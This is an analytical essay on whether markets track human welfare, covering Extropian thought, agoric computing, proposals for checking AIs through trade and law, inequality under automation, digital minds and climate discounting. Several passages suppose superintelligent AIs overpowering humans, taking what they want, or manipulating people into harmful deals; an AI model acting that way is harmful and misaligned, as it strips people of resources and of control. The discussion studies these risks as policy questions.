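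So the argument is better read as a claim about knowledge, namely that free contracts are the best evidence anyone has of what is good for people. This extends Hayek's point about prices to the aims of life. Outsiders who think they know what buyers need better than the buyers do are often wrong, and a system that lets them overrule buyers will repeat their mistakes on a large scale.

But contracts can be misleading evidence. Free contracting gave the vacant plot to the workshop even when all five people could have been better off with the garden, and it gave no information about the child who had no money to bid. There is also other evidence, such as food, health and length of life, which can be measured without looking at contracts. Anyone who says that market economies did better than Soviet planning will probably mention these. Without such independent measures, More would have no way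 to support his claim that markets beat every other known system.

The Extropian documents also contain the argument that even an expert who could identify the good result would have no right to force it on anyone. This argument may be correct, and it probably mattered most to the Extropians. It supports letting people choose, but it gives no reason to expect that a vast economy built from their choices will be good. To show that, More would still need the third of the six premises set out earlier, that what people buy tracks what is good.

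### Markets inside computers

Some transhumanists wanted to extend markets to software. In 1988 the computer scientist Mark Miller and Eric Drexler, best known for his work on nanotechnology, proposed "agoric open systems," named after *agora*, the Greek word for a marketplace. Programs on a computer compete for memory, storage and processing time, and normally a central scheduler decides which program gets what. As More described the proposal, programs would instead bid for these resources. They would pay more for scarce memory than for disk space, and more at busy times. A backup program could wait for cheaper hours at night, while a program answering a user's question would pay the daytime price.

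The scheme needs an equivalent of property. Object-oriented programming already divides software into objects, sections of code that other sections can use but cannot alter. Each object would own its data and methods and could charge for its services. A programmer could combine existing objects into a new product without understanding how they work inside, much as a builder can fit a lock without knowing how to make one. Miller and Drexler also suggested that markets could help neural networks learn. Learning requires identifying which parts of a network contributed to its success, and they expected competition to reward the parts that best estimated the value of other parts' contributions.

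Max More listed agoric computing among the uses of spontaneous order, together with the study of evolution and the brain. But agoric computing supports only the claim that markets are efficient. The computer's owners decide what it is for and how much each program may spend. If the programs trade smoothly but produce a useless answer, the owners can see that and change the budgets. No one can judge and correct the whole economy in this way. Property is also more secure inside the machine, because well-written code can make it impossible for one object to alter another, whereas a court can only punish a thief after the theft.

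### Civilisation as an aligned superintelligence

Miller later helped to apply these ideas to AI in *Gaming the Future*, written with Allison Duettmann and Christine Peterson. The book makes voluntary cooperation the basis for relations between people and machines. Duettmann (2024) introduces an updated edition and credits Miller and Drexler with its key ideas. She argues that people tend to agree only to deals they expect to benefit from, so as a rule of thumb voluntary deals move civilisation in directions that help some people and harm no one.

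The rule of thumb leaves out anyone who is not party to the deal, such as the noisy workshop's neighbours. Duettmann also points out that violence has declined over history while health and education have improved. This is better evidence because it uses measures other than consent, but it comes from a period when humans made all the deals.

The chapter on AI was published earlier as *Welcome New Players* by the Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes advanced technologies. It argues that civilisation is already a superintelligence, because it combines the abilities of many people and institutions to solve problems that none of them could solve alone. It also argues that civilisation is already aligned with human interests, because it increasingly favours voluntary cooperation. The chapter therefore recommends bringing many AIs into the existing system of exchange and letting them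 keep one another in check, rather than building one all-powerful AI and trying to give it the right values. Its model is the US Constitution, which limits officials' powers and sets institutions against each other so that no one has to rely on officials being virtuous.

One reason for this preference is that human beings have never agreed on what is valuable, so no one knows which values to give the all-powerful AI. Another is the danger of war. A country that believed a rival was about to build such an AI might attack first, even if the AI was impossible to build. The plan requires computers to be secure enough that AIs can't simply take what they want. It also requires each participant to be small compared with all the others combined, because an AI that could overpower the rest would have little need to trade.

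A reader of the online edition objected that voluntary interaction has been great for humans but not for orangutans. Orangutans can do things that people can't, yet they contribute nothing to the human economy, and people have taken most of what they had. The reader expected superintelligent AIs to treat humans similarly. The book answers that people and other animals never had a system of voluntary boundaries between them, but people can set one up with AIs before AIs become more powerful than humans. It also relies on comparative advantage, the principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything.

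Comparative advantage shows that some trade would benefit both sides, but not that the weaker side could live on what it earned. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, the economist Robin Hanson recalls that when cars replaced horses, most horses could no longer earn their upkeep. The orangutan objection also has a second part, which better boundaries would not answer. People make systematic mistakes, so a much cleverer trader could get them to accept deals that left them worse off. Preventing this would require a way to tell which deals are good for people. The reader pointed out that anyone who could do that would have solved much of the problem of giving AIs the right values, which voluntary exchange was supposed to avoid.

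The last chapter of the Foresight Institute's *Iterate the Game* returns to the question that divided More and Goertzel. It finds "no objective determination" of whether a future with vastly more minds, most of them living near subsistence, would be better than one with fewer and richer minds. It also accepts that nobody can judge civilisation from outside it. It expresses the hope that careful choices now will agree, more often than chance would predict, with the norms that later emerge from them. But the people of almost any future might approve of the choices that produced them and their norms. Their approval would be weak evidence that the choices were good, for the reason Goertzel gave in 1996.

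### Hanson on law and peace

Hanson was on the Extropians' list during the argument about spontaneous order, and on 28 July he admitted that he had trouble seeing why the idea was so central (Hanson 1996). In his later essays on AI he relied on law. His *Prefer Law to Values*, which the Foresight Institute recommended to its readers, compares living among robots far more capable than people to choosing a country to retire to. A retiree has few skills to sell, so she mostly needs the locals to respect her property, and she is safer if they apply the same law to each other as to her. Hanson thought that if the robots respected property and shared a law with humans, human savings could pay for a comfortable, if not central, place in whatever strange world the robots made.

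Hanson wrote *Seek Peace, Not Values* in response to the philosopher David Chalmers, who had warned that an AI with the wrong values would be a disaster by human standards. Chalmers's example was an AI that values scientific progress and is indifferent to human existence, among whose kind people could not expect to survive for long. Hanson replied that people have three reasons to fear robots, all of them familiar from their dealings with foreigners, and that a difference in values is central only to the first:

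- **Fear of strangers.** Early humans could keep the peace only with people like themselves. Modern people have contracts, laws and treaties, which work between strangers as long as each side knows roughly what to expect from the other.
- **Being outbid.** Rich newcomers may buy up things in limited supply, such as houses with a sea view. Similar values make this worse, because newcomers who prefer mountains will leave the sea views alone.
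- **War and theft.** These remain dangerous, but nations have reduced them mainly by making commitments and checking that others keep them, and much less by coming to resemble one another.

Hanson later added that he did think robots' values made some difference, and that people had things to fear from them. But he argued that worrying about the overall difference in values distracts people from more useful precautions. He recommended that humans and robots live intermingled, so that many alliances would include both, and that the same institutions keep peace among robots and between robots and people.

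These essays answer a narrower question than the one Chalmers raised. If Hanson is right, people would keep their lives and savings while robots decided what to do with nearly everything else. They would be like a retiree who can live safely in a country whose culture she dislikes but has little say in what it becomes. That may satisfy someone who wants only safety and comfort, but it gives someone who cares whether the resources of a galaxy go to something worthwhile no assurance beyond the security of her own share. Even that security depends on whether much more capable AIs would keep respecting human property, which the report takes up later.

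The most direct reply to Hanson, *Everyone else prefers laws to values*, opens with the question "How do you tell what a superhuman AI's values are?" It points out that "shared values" is ambiguous. Two people who each want pleasure for themselves have the same kind of desire, but neither has any reason to help the other. Those who want AIs to share human values mean that an AI should want *people* to get what they want. In principle, such an AI would be far better than a trading partner. Suppose a woman would pay up to $100 for a repair that costs a robot $40 worth of effort. A self-interested robot will do the repair for some price between $40 and $100. If she has only $20, it won't do the repair, but a robot that shares her aims might.

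The reply still agrees with Hanson on most practical questions, because outsiders can't easily check what an AI values. If an AI is much more intelligent than its observers, they can't predict how it will pursue its aims, so they can't tell from an unexpected action whether those aims are good. It is easier to check whether the AI follows rules. People already treat companies this way. A company told to make red paint cheaply may pollute a river. Nobody can calculate whether its decisions serve everyone's values as well as possible, but an inspector can find out whether it broke a pollution limit. The reply makes an exception for an AI that becomes so powerful so quickly that only its programmer has any influence over it. In that case, the AI's values may matter most.

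Both sides therefore accept that an AI with the right aims would be better than one that only trades and obeys the law. They disagree about whether anyone can get such an AI and know that they have it. Law can substitute for shared values only while someone is strong enough to enforce it. The reply also says that companies follow rules because of their incentives, and that AIs would do the same under its proposal.

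### Democratic transhumanism and effective accelerationism

The sociologist James Hughes, himself a transhumanist, criticised the Extropians' politics. In *Citizen Cyborg* (2004) he defended democratic transhumanism, which combines support for human enhancement with social democracy. He agreed with More that adults should be free to change their own bodies and minds, but he wanted governments to ensure that enhancement technologies are safe and available to everyone, whatever their income. He also held that people are generally happier when they gain rational control over the social and natural forces that shape their lives. He thought citizens should be able to intervene when they dislike what the market produces, whereas More had treated the market as an order that works because no one controls it.

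Hughes's case for public provision directly addresses unequal bidding. If the rich could buy longer lives and better memories, they could use these to earn more and buy further improvements, so bidding would become more unequal over time. Public provision would interrupt that process, but it would not settle which enhancements are worth having. A market could sell harmful enhancements, but a majority could just as easily ban valuable ones, which is the danger More had in mind when he asked for constitutional protection of people's freedom to modify themselves.

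Supporters of effective accelerationism, a movement that began online in 2022, want AI and other technologies to develop as fast as possible. They trust "techno-capital", the combination of technology and markets in which each invention brings in the money for the next. In his *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), the investor Marc Andreessen borrowed the idea of a techno-capital machine from the philosopher Nick Land and insisted that the machine serves people. The movement's founders, by contrast, professed no particular loyalty to biological life and described growth as part of the universe's tendency towards systems that capture and use more energy.

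Andreessen's claim that techno-capital serves people can be tested against how people's lives go, and it could turn out to be false. The founders' version is harder to test because it treats the system's growth as the goal. A system that grew by using up everything people care about would still meet their standard. Max More, by contrast, asked individuals to choose freely and acknowledged that some of the orders that emerge would be bad.

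## Whose bids count

The first of the six premises is that everyone whose interests count can bid with a weight that matches her stake. This premise is hard to defend once some people are richer than others.

An extra dollar usually matters less to someone who is already rich. Economists often model this with logarithmic utility, under which welfare rises by the same amount whenever consumption rises by the same percentage. Raising a poor woman's consumption from $2,000 to $2,200 a year then adds as much to her welfare as raising a rich woman's from $2 million to $2.2 million adds to hers.

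Suppose a woman consumes *c* dollars a year, so that her welfare is ln *c*, and something on sale would raise her welfare by a small amount *g*. The most she would pay for it, *w*, is the sum that would leave her exactly as well off as before:

ln(*c* − *w*) + *g* = ln *c*, so *w* = *c*(1 − e^(−*g*)) ≈ *cg*

The most a person would pay for something is roughly her consumption times her gain in welfare. If the last dose of a medicine would raise the poor woman's welfare by 0.1, about as much as a 10 per cent increase in consumption, she would pay up to $190 for it. If it would raise the rich woman's welfare by only 0.0002, she would pay up to $400. The rich woman gets the medicine, although the poor one would have gained 500 times as much.

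How much bids mislead depends on how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. If it were worth the same to everyone, bids would track gains exactly. If its value were inversely proportional to the square of consumption, someone a thousand times richer could outbid a person with almost a million times as much to gain. Some economists object that nobody can compare one person's welfare with another's. If they are right, nobody can claim that the medicine went to the person who gained most from it, so the objection doesn't support the premise.

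### Dworkin against Posner

In *Utilitarianism, economics and legal theory*, the legal scholar Richard Posner (1979) proposed that the law should maximise a society's wealth, meaning the value of everything in it, measured by what people would pay for things or, if they already own them, what they would demand to give them up. He recognised that maximising wealth does not always maximise happiness, and gave the example of a scarce, expensive extract that helps children grow. A poor family's child will be a dwarf without it, while a rich family's child will reach normal height anyway but could gain a few more inches. The rich family buys it. By Posner's definition, the extract is more valuable in the rich family's hands, even though it would bring more happiness in the poor family's.

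Posner thought wealth maximisation protected people better than utilitarianism, the view that we should produce as much happiness as possible. If a sadist would enjoy hurting someone more than the victim would suffer, a utilitarian has some reason to let him. Under Posner's principle, the sadist has to buy the victim's consent. Hammond, in *The Economics of Justice and the Criterion of Wealth Maximization*, quotes Posner's claim that wealth maximisation is the firmer foundation for ethics.

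The philosopher Ronald Dworkin (1980), in *Is Wealth a Value?*, argued that wealth has no value in itself. He imagined that Derek, who is poor and sick, has a book that is one of his few comforts. Derek would sell it for $2 because he needs medicine. Amartya, who is rich, would pay $3 for it on the slim chance that he might read it one day. A tyrant takes the book from Derek and gives it to Amartya, paying Derek nothing. Society is now a dollar wealthier by Posner's measure. Dworkin denied that this makes society better in any respect, so he saw no gain to weigh against Derek's loss. Wealth may still be a useful means to something else, but its defenders then have to show that more wealth helps to achieve it.

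Dworkin also argued that wealth maximisation cannot settle who should own what in the first place. A talented woman who owns her labour may refuse any price a master could offer. If the master owns it from the start, she may be too poor to buy it. Either arrangement looks efficient once it exists, because what people can pay depends on what they already have. So the victim in Posner's example is safe from the sadist only if some other principle has already given her the rights to her own body. Posner replied to Dworkin in *The Value of Wealth* (1980), but by the mid-1980s he was calling wealth maximisation an incomplete guide.

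### Redistribute first, trade afterwards

Few defenders of markets now need Posner's principle. They can blame the way money is distributed and propose redistributing some of it. With enough cash, the poor family could outbid the rich one for the extract, or buy something it needed more. Goldstein and Salib argue this way, conceding that a dollar means less to the rich and relying on elected governments to make the transfers.

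Dworkin's own ideal was a strict version of the same idea. First Things' *Sovereign Virtue*, a review of his book of that name, describes an auction of all of a society's material resources in which everyone starts with the same amount of artificial money. Bidding continues until nobody prefers someone else's bundle to their own. Dworkin wanted an auction because, as Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* explain, a fair share should reflect how much other people give up by not having the things in it, and rival bids measure that. He accepted bidding as long as people bid from equal positions.

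The reply works only if the state can tax the rich without driving their wealth abroad, and can do so again whenever new fortunes grow. The state must also be willing to do this, even if the rich have more influence over it than the poor. And national governments mostly redistribute among their own citizens, so the family that cannot afford the extract gets no help from a rich country's taxes if it lives somewhere else. Trade continues in the meantime, and where the state fails, people bid with the wealth they already have.

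### When machines earn the income

Most people today get their bidding power from work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century*, Trammell and Patel (2025) ask what would happen if machines could do all of it. They think the economist Thomas Piketty was wrong about the past when he claimed that inequality tends to grow over the generations because the rich save more and earn higher returns. As the rich accumulated capital, the return on it fell and wages rose, because capital needed workers to use it. A worker with two hands, for example, has little use for a third hammer. Robots that need no workers would remove this limit on inequality. Capital's share of income, which has moved between 20 and 40 per cent in developed countries, would then rise towards 100 per cent.

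Trammell and Patel measure the effect with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same amount and 1 when one person has everything. In the United States it is 0.42 for income and 0.75 for wealth. If all income came from capital and everyone owned the same mix of assets, the figure for income would rise to about 0.75. They expect it to go even higher, because poorer Americans hold about half their wealth in housing, which contributes little to an automated economy, and 42 per cent of Americans own no shares. Inequality might settle at, say, 0.95 if everyone then saved at the same rate and earned the same return, and it could keep growing if the rich saved at a higher rate and earned higher returns. The highest income figure on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. Poor countries would also lose their main way of catching up, which has been to import machines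 for underused workers to operate.

Trammell and Patel see a steep, progressive and global tax on capital as essentially the only remedy. Full automation would make such a tax easier to justify, since governments would no longer need to reward hard work, but it would also make capital harder to tax. Suppose an investor has equal amounts of capital in two countries and, when one raises its tax, sends all new investment to the other. At a return of 5 per cent a year, the low-tax country would hold twice as much of her capital as the high-tax one after about a decade. At 100 per cent, this would take less than a year. States would have to act quickly and together, or the redistribution that is supposed to come before trade would not happen.

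The economist Brian Albrecht (2026) thinks they have jumped to an extreme case. *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* argues that labour's share can fall to zero only if machines are perfect substitutes for people, or if capital grows for ever without its return dropping below what savers demand. Scarce land or energy could stop that growth, and so could fast progress, because investors want compensation for machines that soon become obsolete. Capital's share might therefore rise to 60 or 70 per cent and stay there. Albrecht warns that a tax on capital would then hurt workers, because it would reduce investment and make their labour less productive.

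Albrecht's warning about the tax matters because it would apply during any transition. But bids could become very unequal long before labour's share reached zero. Suppose the richest tenth of people own 80 per cent of capital and earn 30 per cent of wages. They would get 45 per cent of all income when capital's share is 30 per cent, 65 per cent when it is 70 per cent, and 80 per cent when it is 100 per cent. Albrecht thinks capital's share might stop rising at 70 per cent, but more than half of the increase in the richest tenth's share of income would have happened by then.

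Others reply that extreme inequality would be harmless if everyone were rich. Astral Codex Ten's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* notes that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has pledged to give away a tenth of his wealth, so the worst outcome in a future run by a few oligarchs might be owning a moon in one of his galaxies. In *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI*, Bostrom (2025) calculates that if one slightly generous person owned 1,000 galaxies and gave 0.1 per cent of them to the people now alive, each would get about ten solar systems.

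If this happened, it would answer the worry about poverty, but one donor's values would still determine the use of 99.9 per cent of the galaxies. Everyone else together would decide the use of only the remaining 0.1 per cent. Even the relief from poverty would depend on the donor choosing to give, and Bostrom doubts that anyone can be sure how donors will behave after such a transformation.

### Seizing space first

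Someone must own the galaxies before anyone can give them away. MacAskill thinks it reasonably likely that whichever country or company grabs resources in space first will keep them indefinitely, which he calls "seizers keepers". He and Fin Moorhouse fear that a tiny number of people could end up controlling most of what there is. Current law offers little guidance. The Space Settlement Institute's *Who Legally Owns the Land When SpaceX Builds a City on the Moon?* points out that the Outer Space Treaty of 1967 stops nations from claiming territory but does not mention private property. But the institute campaigns for laws recognising settlers' claims, and many lawyers think the treaty rules out private claims too.

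Goldstein and Salib argue that the first owners of a resource may not keep their advantage. Rockefeller and Carnegie had enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Owners sell to people who can make better use of a resource. An owner who holds out for a higher price gives others a reason to invent substitutes, and a government can break up a company that grows too powerful. Goldstein and Salib conclude that clear, medium-sized private claims tend to work best, even if they go to whoever arrives first.

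This is a good answer to the fear that the first owner will leave a resource idle or use it badly, but it does not address the fact that the first owner keeps the sale price. Suppose a man had fenced off the town's vacant plot before the sale and then sold it to the workshop's owner for $80. The plot would still become a workshop, but he would have the $80 instead of the town, and he could use it to outbid someone else in a later sale.

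Standard Oil followed this pattern. After the US Supreme Court ordered its break-up in 1911, Rockefeller kept his shares in the successor companies and became richer as the shares rose. His oil money had already helped to found the University of Chicago, and it later endowed the Rockefeller Foundation. Many people may approve of these ends, but he was able to choose them because he had gained control of so much of the oil business early. Over the following century, gifts, taxes and division among heirs shrank his fortune relative to the economy. Trammell and Patel expect these effects to weaken if owners live much longer or use trusts to stop their heirs from spending.

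Substitutes may also do less to limit resource owners' power in space. Kerosene replaced whale oil, but nothing can replace matter and energy in general, although people can learn to get more out of each unit. Trammell and Patel estimate that natural resources now earn only about 5 per cent of the world's income, but they expect that share to approach 100 per cent once machines have filled the available space and adding more would require more territory. Early claims on the Moon might therefore give their owners little power for a long time, but the claims that look least valuable today could eventually provide most of the bidding power.

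MacAskill and Moorhouse mention common ownership and equal division among all people as alternatives, without endorsing either. Goldstein and Salib object that common owners neglect or overuse what they share. Their objections are weaker against a public auction that gave each claim to a single owner and divided the proceeds equally, because the resources would go to much the same users as under "seizers keepers". But an auction would reduce the reward for exploring, and it would need an authority strong enough to evict anyone who took a galaxy without paying, which nobody has now.

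### Selling shares to everyone

Bostrom's main proposal, open global investment, is to spread ownership before the wealth appears. One or more companies would develop artificial general intelligence (AI able to do most of what people can do), and people and governments everywhere could buy their shares. In one version, anyone could buy shares with one vote each, only citizens of countries that had signed up to a framework for responsible AI could buy shares with ten votes, and founders and other key parties might get shares with 1,000 votes. Any foreign country might be limited to a stake of about 20 per cent. The host government would regulate the companies but promise not to seize them, and Bostrom hopes that powerful people who owned shares would hold it to that promise.

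He compares this with an AI project owned by the US government. The United States has 4.2 per cent of the world's people. If they shared the project equally and everyone else got nothing, the worldwide Gini coefficient for ownership would be about 0.96. He roughly estimates the coefficient for global stock ownership at between 0.90 and 0.92. So open investment would be less unequal than nationalisation, at least if Americans kept all the proceeds of the national project. They might not, since a government can give money abroad whether it owns an AI company or only taxes one.

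But open investment mostly preserves existing inequality. A saver with $1,000 can buy $1,000 of shares, and a fund with $1 billion can buy a million times as many. If the shares rise a hundredfold, the fund still has a million times the saver's bidding power. Someone with no savings gets nothing unless a government or charity buys shares for her. Bostrom admits that people in poor countries would have very little influence, and asks what realistic alternative would give them more. His plan does address one of Trammell and Patel's worries, that ordinary investors can't buy into the private companies that grow fastest.

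Bostrom's plan is harder to reconcile with Trammell and Patel's remedy. He wants governments to promise not to impose confiscatory taxes on the company, while they think heavy taxes on capital are needed to keep inequality within bounds. The more secure the promise, the harder it becomes to redistribute later, so a society that adopted the plan would want to spread the shares widely at the start, perhaps by giving some away. Bostrom describes the plan as "basically the status quo" and says he isn't putting it forward out of great conviction.

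### Those who cannot bid

Even equal shares for every person would leave out anyone who cannot own things. A caged hen has a great deal at stake in the egg market, but her suffering affects prices only through people who care about it. If better housing adds ten cents to the cost of an egg and a shopper would pay only four cents extra for the hen's sake, the hen stays in the cage, however badly she suffers. Redistribution does not help, because a hen can't spend money. Donors could fund a trust to buy hens better conditions, but its budget would depend on how much the donors cared. Voters can ban cages, and some have, but hens cannot vote, so these bans also depend on people's concern for them.

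Digital minds could be in the same position. A digital mind runs on a computer, whether it is an AI or a copy of a human brain, and it may have interests. Nobody yet knows how to tell whether an AI does. If an AI has interests but the law treats it as a company's property, Dworkin's point about labour applies to it. The company owns whatever the AI earns, so the AI cannot buy its freedom or better treatment. Legal rights could change this, but giving digital minds money raises a problem that does not arise with hens.

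Digital minds can be copied. *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* (2021), by Carl Shulman and Bostrom, considers minds that could multiply far faster than humans and gain much more from each unit of resources. If one such mind makes a million copies of itself and they divide its money equally, each has a millionth of the original's consumption. By the formula above, each would then pay a millionth as much for the same gain in welfare. Together they would bid only what the original would have bid alone, although a million minds now stand to benefit.

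A government could correct this by giving every mind the same income. But then anyone who wanted more bidding power for a cause could create copies of minds that support it. Goldstein and Salib think markets, unlike elections, can cope with minds being cheap to copy. That seems right as long as the copies bring no new money, but that lack of money is also why the market undercounts them.

Paying each mind according to how much it would gain from another dollar would not solve the problem. Engineers could build minds that cost almost nothing to run and whose welfare kept rising steeply with every extra dollar. A government trying to maximise total welfare would give them nearly all the money, leaving little for people. Any scheme that bases income on need or desire rewards whoever builds the minds that need or want the most. Equal incomes would instead reward whoever builds the most minds.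 To prevent both, someone would have to control which minds are made, or make their creators pay for them.

Shulman and Bostrom suggest that the conflict between humans and digital minds over resources may be less severe than it looks. If digital minds received 99.99 per cent of a vastly larger stock of resources and humans the rest, the outcome would be nearly ideal for someone who wants to maximise total welfare, and humans could still be far richer than they are today. But with only 0.01 per cent of the money, humans could have very little influence through their bids on what the rest of the economy did.

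## How later people enter today's prices

Everyone who will be alive in 2226 has a stake in what happens now to forests, fuel and the climate, but none of them can bid in today's markets. According to the second premise, their interests still affect today's prices through living people who care about them or hope to profit from them. Either way, the interest rate determines how much a benefit two centuries from now is worth compared with one this year.

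### The interest rate as a price

An interest rate is the rate at which present dollars exchange for later ones. If $100 lent today returns $103 next year, after inflation, then a dollar due next year is worth about 97 cents now, which economists call its present value. At a yearly discount rate *r*, a dollar due in *t* years has a present value of 1/(1 + *r*)^*t*, so even a small rate greatly reduces the value of dollars due far in the future. At 3 per cent, a dollar due in a century is worth about 5 cents now, and one due in two centuries about a quarter of a cent.

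People may want interest because they are impatient, or because they expect to be richer later, when an extra dollar will do less for them. The Ramsey rule, named after the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, adds the two together:

*r* = *δ* + *ηg*

Here *δ* is the pure rate of time preference, the yearly rate at which someone discounts welfare just because it comes later. *g* is the growth rate of consumption, and *η* measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value as people get richer. Under the logarithmic utility used earlier, *η* is 1, so doubling a woman's consumption halves the value of an extra dollar to her. If *η* is 2, doubling her consumption cuts that value to a quarter.

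The rule follows from asking when a saver would stop saving. If she puts aside one more dollar, she has 1 + *r* dollars next year. She divides their value by 1 + *δ* for impatience and by (1 + *g*)^*η* because she will be richer. Once she has saved as much as she wants, the result must equal the dollar she gave up:

(1 + *r*) / [(1 + *δ*)(1 + *g*)^*η*] = 1, so *r* ≈ *δ* + *ηg*

With growth of 2 per cent and an *η* of 1, even a perfectly patient person wants about 2 per cent interest. If AI raised growth to 10 per cent, she would want about 10 per cent, so some economists look for forecasts of AI in interest rates. The rule is only a rough guide to real markets, since it leaves out risk and assumes people can borrow and save freely. It can be used to describe how people save for themselves, or a government can use it to decide how to weigh costs and benefits that fall on different generations.

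### Stern against Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the British government and called for large, early cuts in emissions. He used a discount rate of around 1.4 per cent, whereas much of the earlier work had used market interest rates of well above 2 per cent, according to *Ethics and Discounting Global Warming Damages* in the magazine Resources. His analysis implied that a ton of carbon dioxide did roughly $85 of damage if emissions continued unchecked.

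Nordhaus (2007), in *A Review of the Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, objected that this conclusion depended decisively on a near-zero rate of impatience combined with a particular utility function. He thought it would not hold under assumptions closer to market interest and savings rates. His own climate model at the time had a rate of about 5.5 per cent for the coming decades. The table compares the two economists' figures, then swaps their values of *δ*.

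| Figures | *δ* | *η* | *g* | *r* | Present value of $1 million in 200 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stern | 0.1% | 1 | 1.3% | 1.4% | $62,000 |
| Stern, with Nordhaus's *δ* | 1.5% | 1 | 1.3% | 2.8% | $4,000 |
| Nordhaus, with Stern's *δ* | 0.1% | 2 | 2% | 4.1% | $320 |
| Nordhaus | 1.5% | 2 | 2% | 5.5% | $22 |

On Stern's figures, it is worth spending up to $62,000 today to prevent $1 million of damage in 200 years, compared with $22 on Nordhaus's. This comparison exaggerates the gap, because the discount rate in Nordhaus's model falls as growth slows. At a constant 4 per cent, the amount would be about $390.

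Impatience accounts for only 1.4 of the 4.1 percentage points between the two discount rates. The rest comes from different assumptions about growth and about how much less a dollar is worth to the rich. Stern set *δ* at 0.1 per cent rather than zero to allow for a 0.1 per cent chance each year that a catastrophe would leave nobody to benefit, which comes to about 10 per cent a century.

### Market rates or ethical ones?

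Market rates matter because they show what money could earn if it were invested instead. Suppose a sea wall costs $1 million today and would prevent $50 million of flood damage in a century. The same $1 million, invested at 5.5 per cent, would grow to about $211 million. People could then let the flood come, pay for the damage and have about $161 million left. This argument doesn't treat later people as less important, but it assumes that money can replace what the flood's victims lost. It also assumes that people will leave the fund alone for a century and then give it to the victims, even though everyone alive in between will have a chance to spend it on something else.

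Critics also asked how much a society with Stern's values would save. With an *η* of 1, a planner who wants to maximise welfare over time consumes roughly a fraction *δ* of all wealth each year. If *δ* is 0.1 per cent and wealth earns 4 per cent, she saves 97.5 per cent of income. No society saves nearly this much, and few people think it should. The saving rate is much lower if technology would make later people richer without extra saving, so the result doesn't refute Stern, but it does show that giving all generations nearly equal weight can require large sacrifices from people alive today.

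The main objection to market rates is that they come from the wrong people's decisions. A woman of forty who saves for retirement weighs her own later years against this one, and if she is impatient, she bears the consequences herself. Her choice is weak evidence of how much weight to give a flood victim born in 2180, who had no part in it. In a later paper, *Ethics equity and the economics of climate change* (2015), Stern discusses the problems with relying on market information for such decisions and finds little to support discriminating between people by date of birth.

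The objection is easier to see when lives are discounted. *Capitalism and the very long term* (Venkatesh 2025) quotes a calculation by the economist Tyler Cowen and the philosopher Derek Parfit. At a discount rate of 1 per cent a year, one life today can outweigh a million lives about 1,400 years from now. At 10 per cent, it can outweigh a million lives 145 years from now.

In *Ethics of the Discount Rate in the Stern Review*, Beckerman and Hepburn (2007) reply that Stern ignored a respectable moral tradition, which they trace to David Hume. On these agent-relative views, people may give more weight to those close to them, as parents do to their children. They think this matches public attitudes around the world and would justify discounting the welfare of later generations. Such partiality may justify some discounting, but hardly a constant yearly rate. A stranger born 500 years from now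 is barely more distant from anyone alive today than one born 400 years from now, yet at Nordhaus's *δ* the extra century cuts the weight of her welfare by more than three-quarters.

Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was also sceptical of Stern's low rate, but argued that economists are much less sure which rate to use than they usually admit. This uncertainty gives the far future more weight than the average rate would. Suppose Stern's rate and Nordhaus's each have a 50 per cent chance of being right for the next two centuries. Discounting at their average, 3.45 per cent, would make the $1 million worth about $1,100 today. But the expected present value is the average of $62,000 and $22, or about $31,000, which corresponds to a constant rate of only 1.75 per cent. Nearly all of that value comes from the lower rate, because the higher one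 makes the distant benefit almost worthless.

Both sides of the dispute are partly right. A government that wants to help later people should look at market returns, because investing the money may help them more than building a sea wall. But market returns don't show how much the government should be willing to give up for later people.

### When nobody can bid for later people

A low present value doesn't by itself mean that a market has failed. Suppose that in fifty years someone not yet born would pay $100 to use a mature garden on the town's vacant plot. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, that $100 is worth about $23 today. If the garden has a gate, so that its owner can charge for entry, an investor could count the $23 when she decides whether to plant it, even if she expects to die in twenty years. She could sell the garden to a younger investor, who could sell it in turn, and whoever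 owns it when the visitor arrives would collect the $100. Through this chain of owners, the visitor in effect bids $23 for the plot today.

Without a gate, no owner can charge her, so her $23 bid disappears. This is a missing market. The reduction from $100 to $23 has other causes:

- **Expected growth.** If the visitor will be richer than people are now, $100 will mean less to her than it would to them. The price rightly takes this into account.
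- **Impatience.** If living people care less about later welfare, the price reflects that too. It may be wrong of them to extend this to other people's lives, but the market isn't failing to register what its traders want.

A government could correct for the missing bid by paying for the garden out of taxes. To correct for impatience, it would have to overrule its citizens' preferences about the future. Discounting for growth needs no correction if the growth forecast is right and applies to the people affected. But if a drought victim in 2100 will be poorer than today's taxpayers, using an average growth rate makes helping her look less valuable than it is.

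### Does long-term welfare count against capitalism?

Venkatesh, a philosopher, argues that concern for people in the far future gives us reason to make economies less capitalist, and perhaps to replace capitalism. He is more confident of the first conclusion. By capitalism he means that private owners, competing in markets, control most production. He argues from the premise that market prices systematically give too little weight to later people's interests. He aims the argument partly at longtermists, who hold that the effects of our actions on the very distant future matter enormously.

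Venkatesh takes the idea of a chain of owners from the philosopher John Broome, who imagined a forester choosing between oaks and redwoods that nobody will fell for centuries. She picks the species that will fetch the higher price when she sells the forest, and that price depends on what later buyers expect to receive. Venkatesh replies that the chain might break before the trees are ready. A government might seize the forest, people might come to think selling land is wrong, or civilisation might collapse. Even if the forester knew which trees people would want in ten thousand years, she couldn't be sure a market would still link her to those people.

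Some of these events would harm later people as well as investors, but others would harm only investors. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is 0.1 per cent, and a forest's owner faces a separate yearly risk of 0.5 per cent of losing her claim. After 200 years, there is an 82 per cent chance that people will still be there to use the trees, but only a 30 per cent chance that the owner will be paid for them. She will therefore invest too little, even if she is perfectly patient. A public forester could ignore the second risk, since people could use the trees whoever owned them.

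Venkatesh also argues that investors discount too steeply. He cites an average real return of 1.7 per cent on long-term US government debt over thirty years, a rate at which $20 grows to more than $400 million in a thousand years. He contrasts this with Stern's 0.1 per cent for the risk of catastrophe. But that 0.1 per cent is Stern's *δ*, which applies to welfare. The bond rate applies to money, so it should be compared with Stern's full 1.4 per cent. At 1.7 per cent, $1 million in 200 years is worth about $34,000 today, compared with $62,000 at Stern's rate. That gap is much smaller than the one between Stern and Nordhaus.

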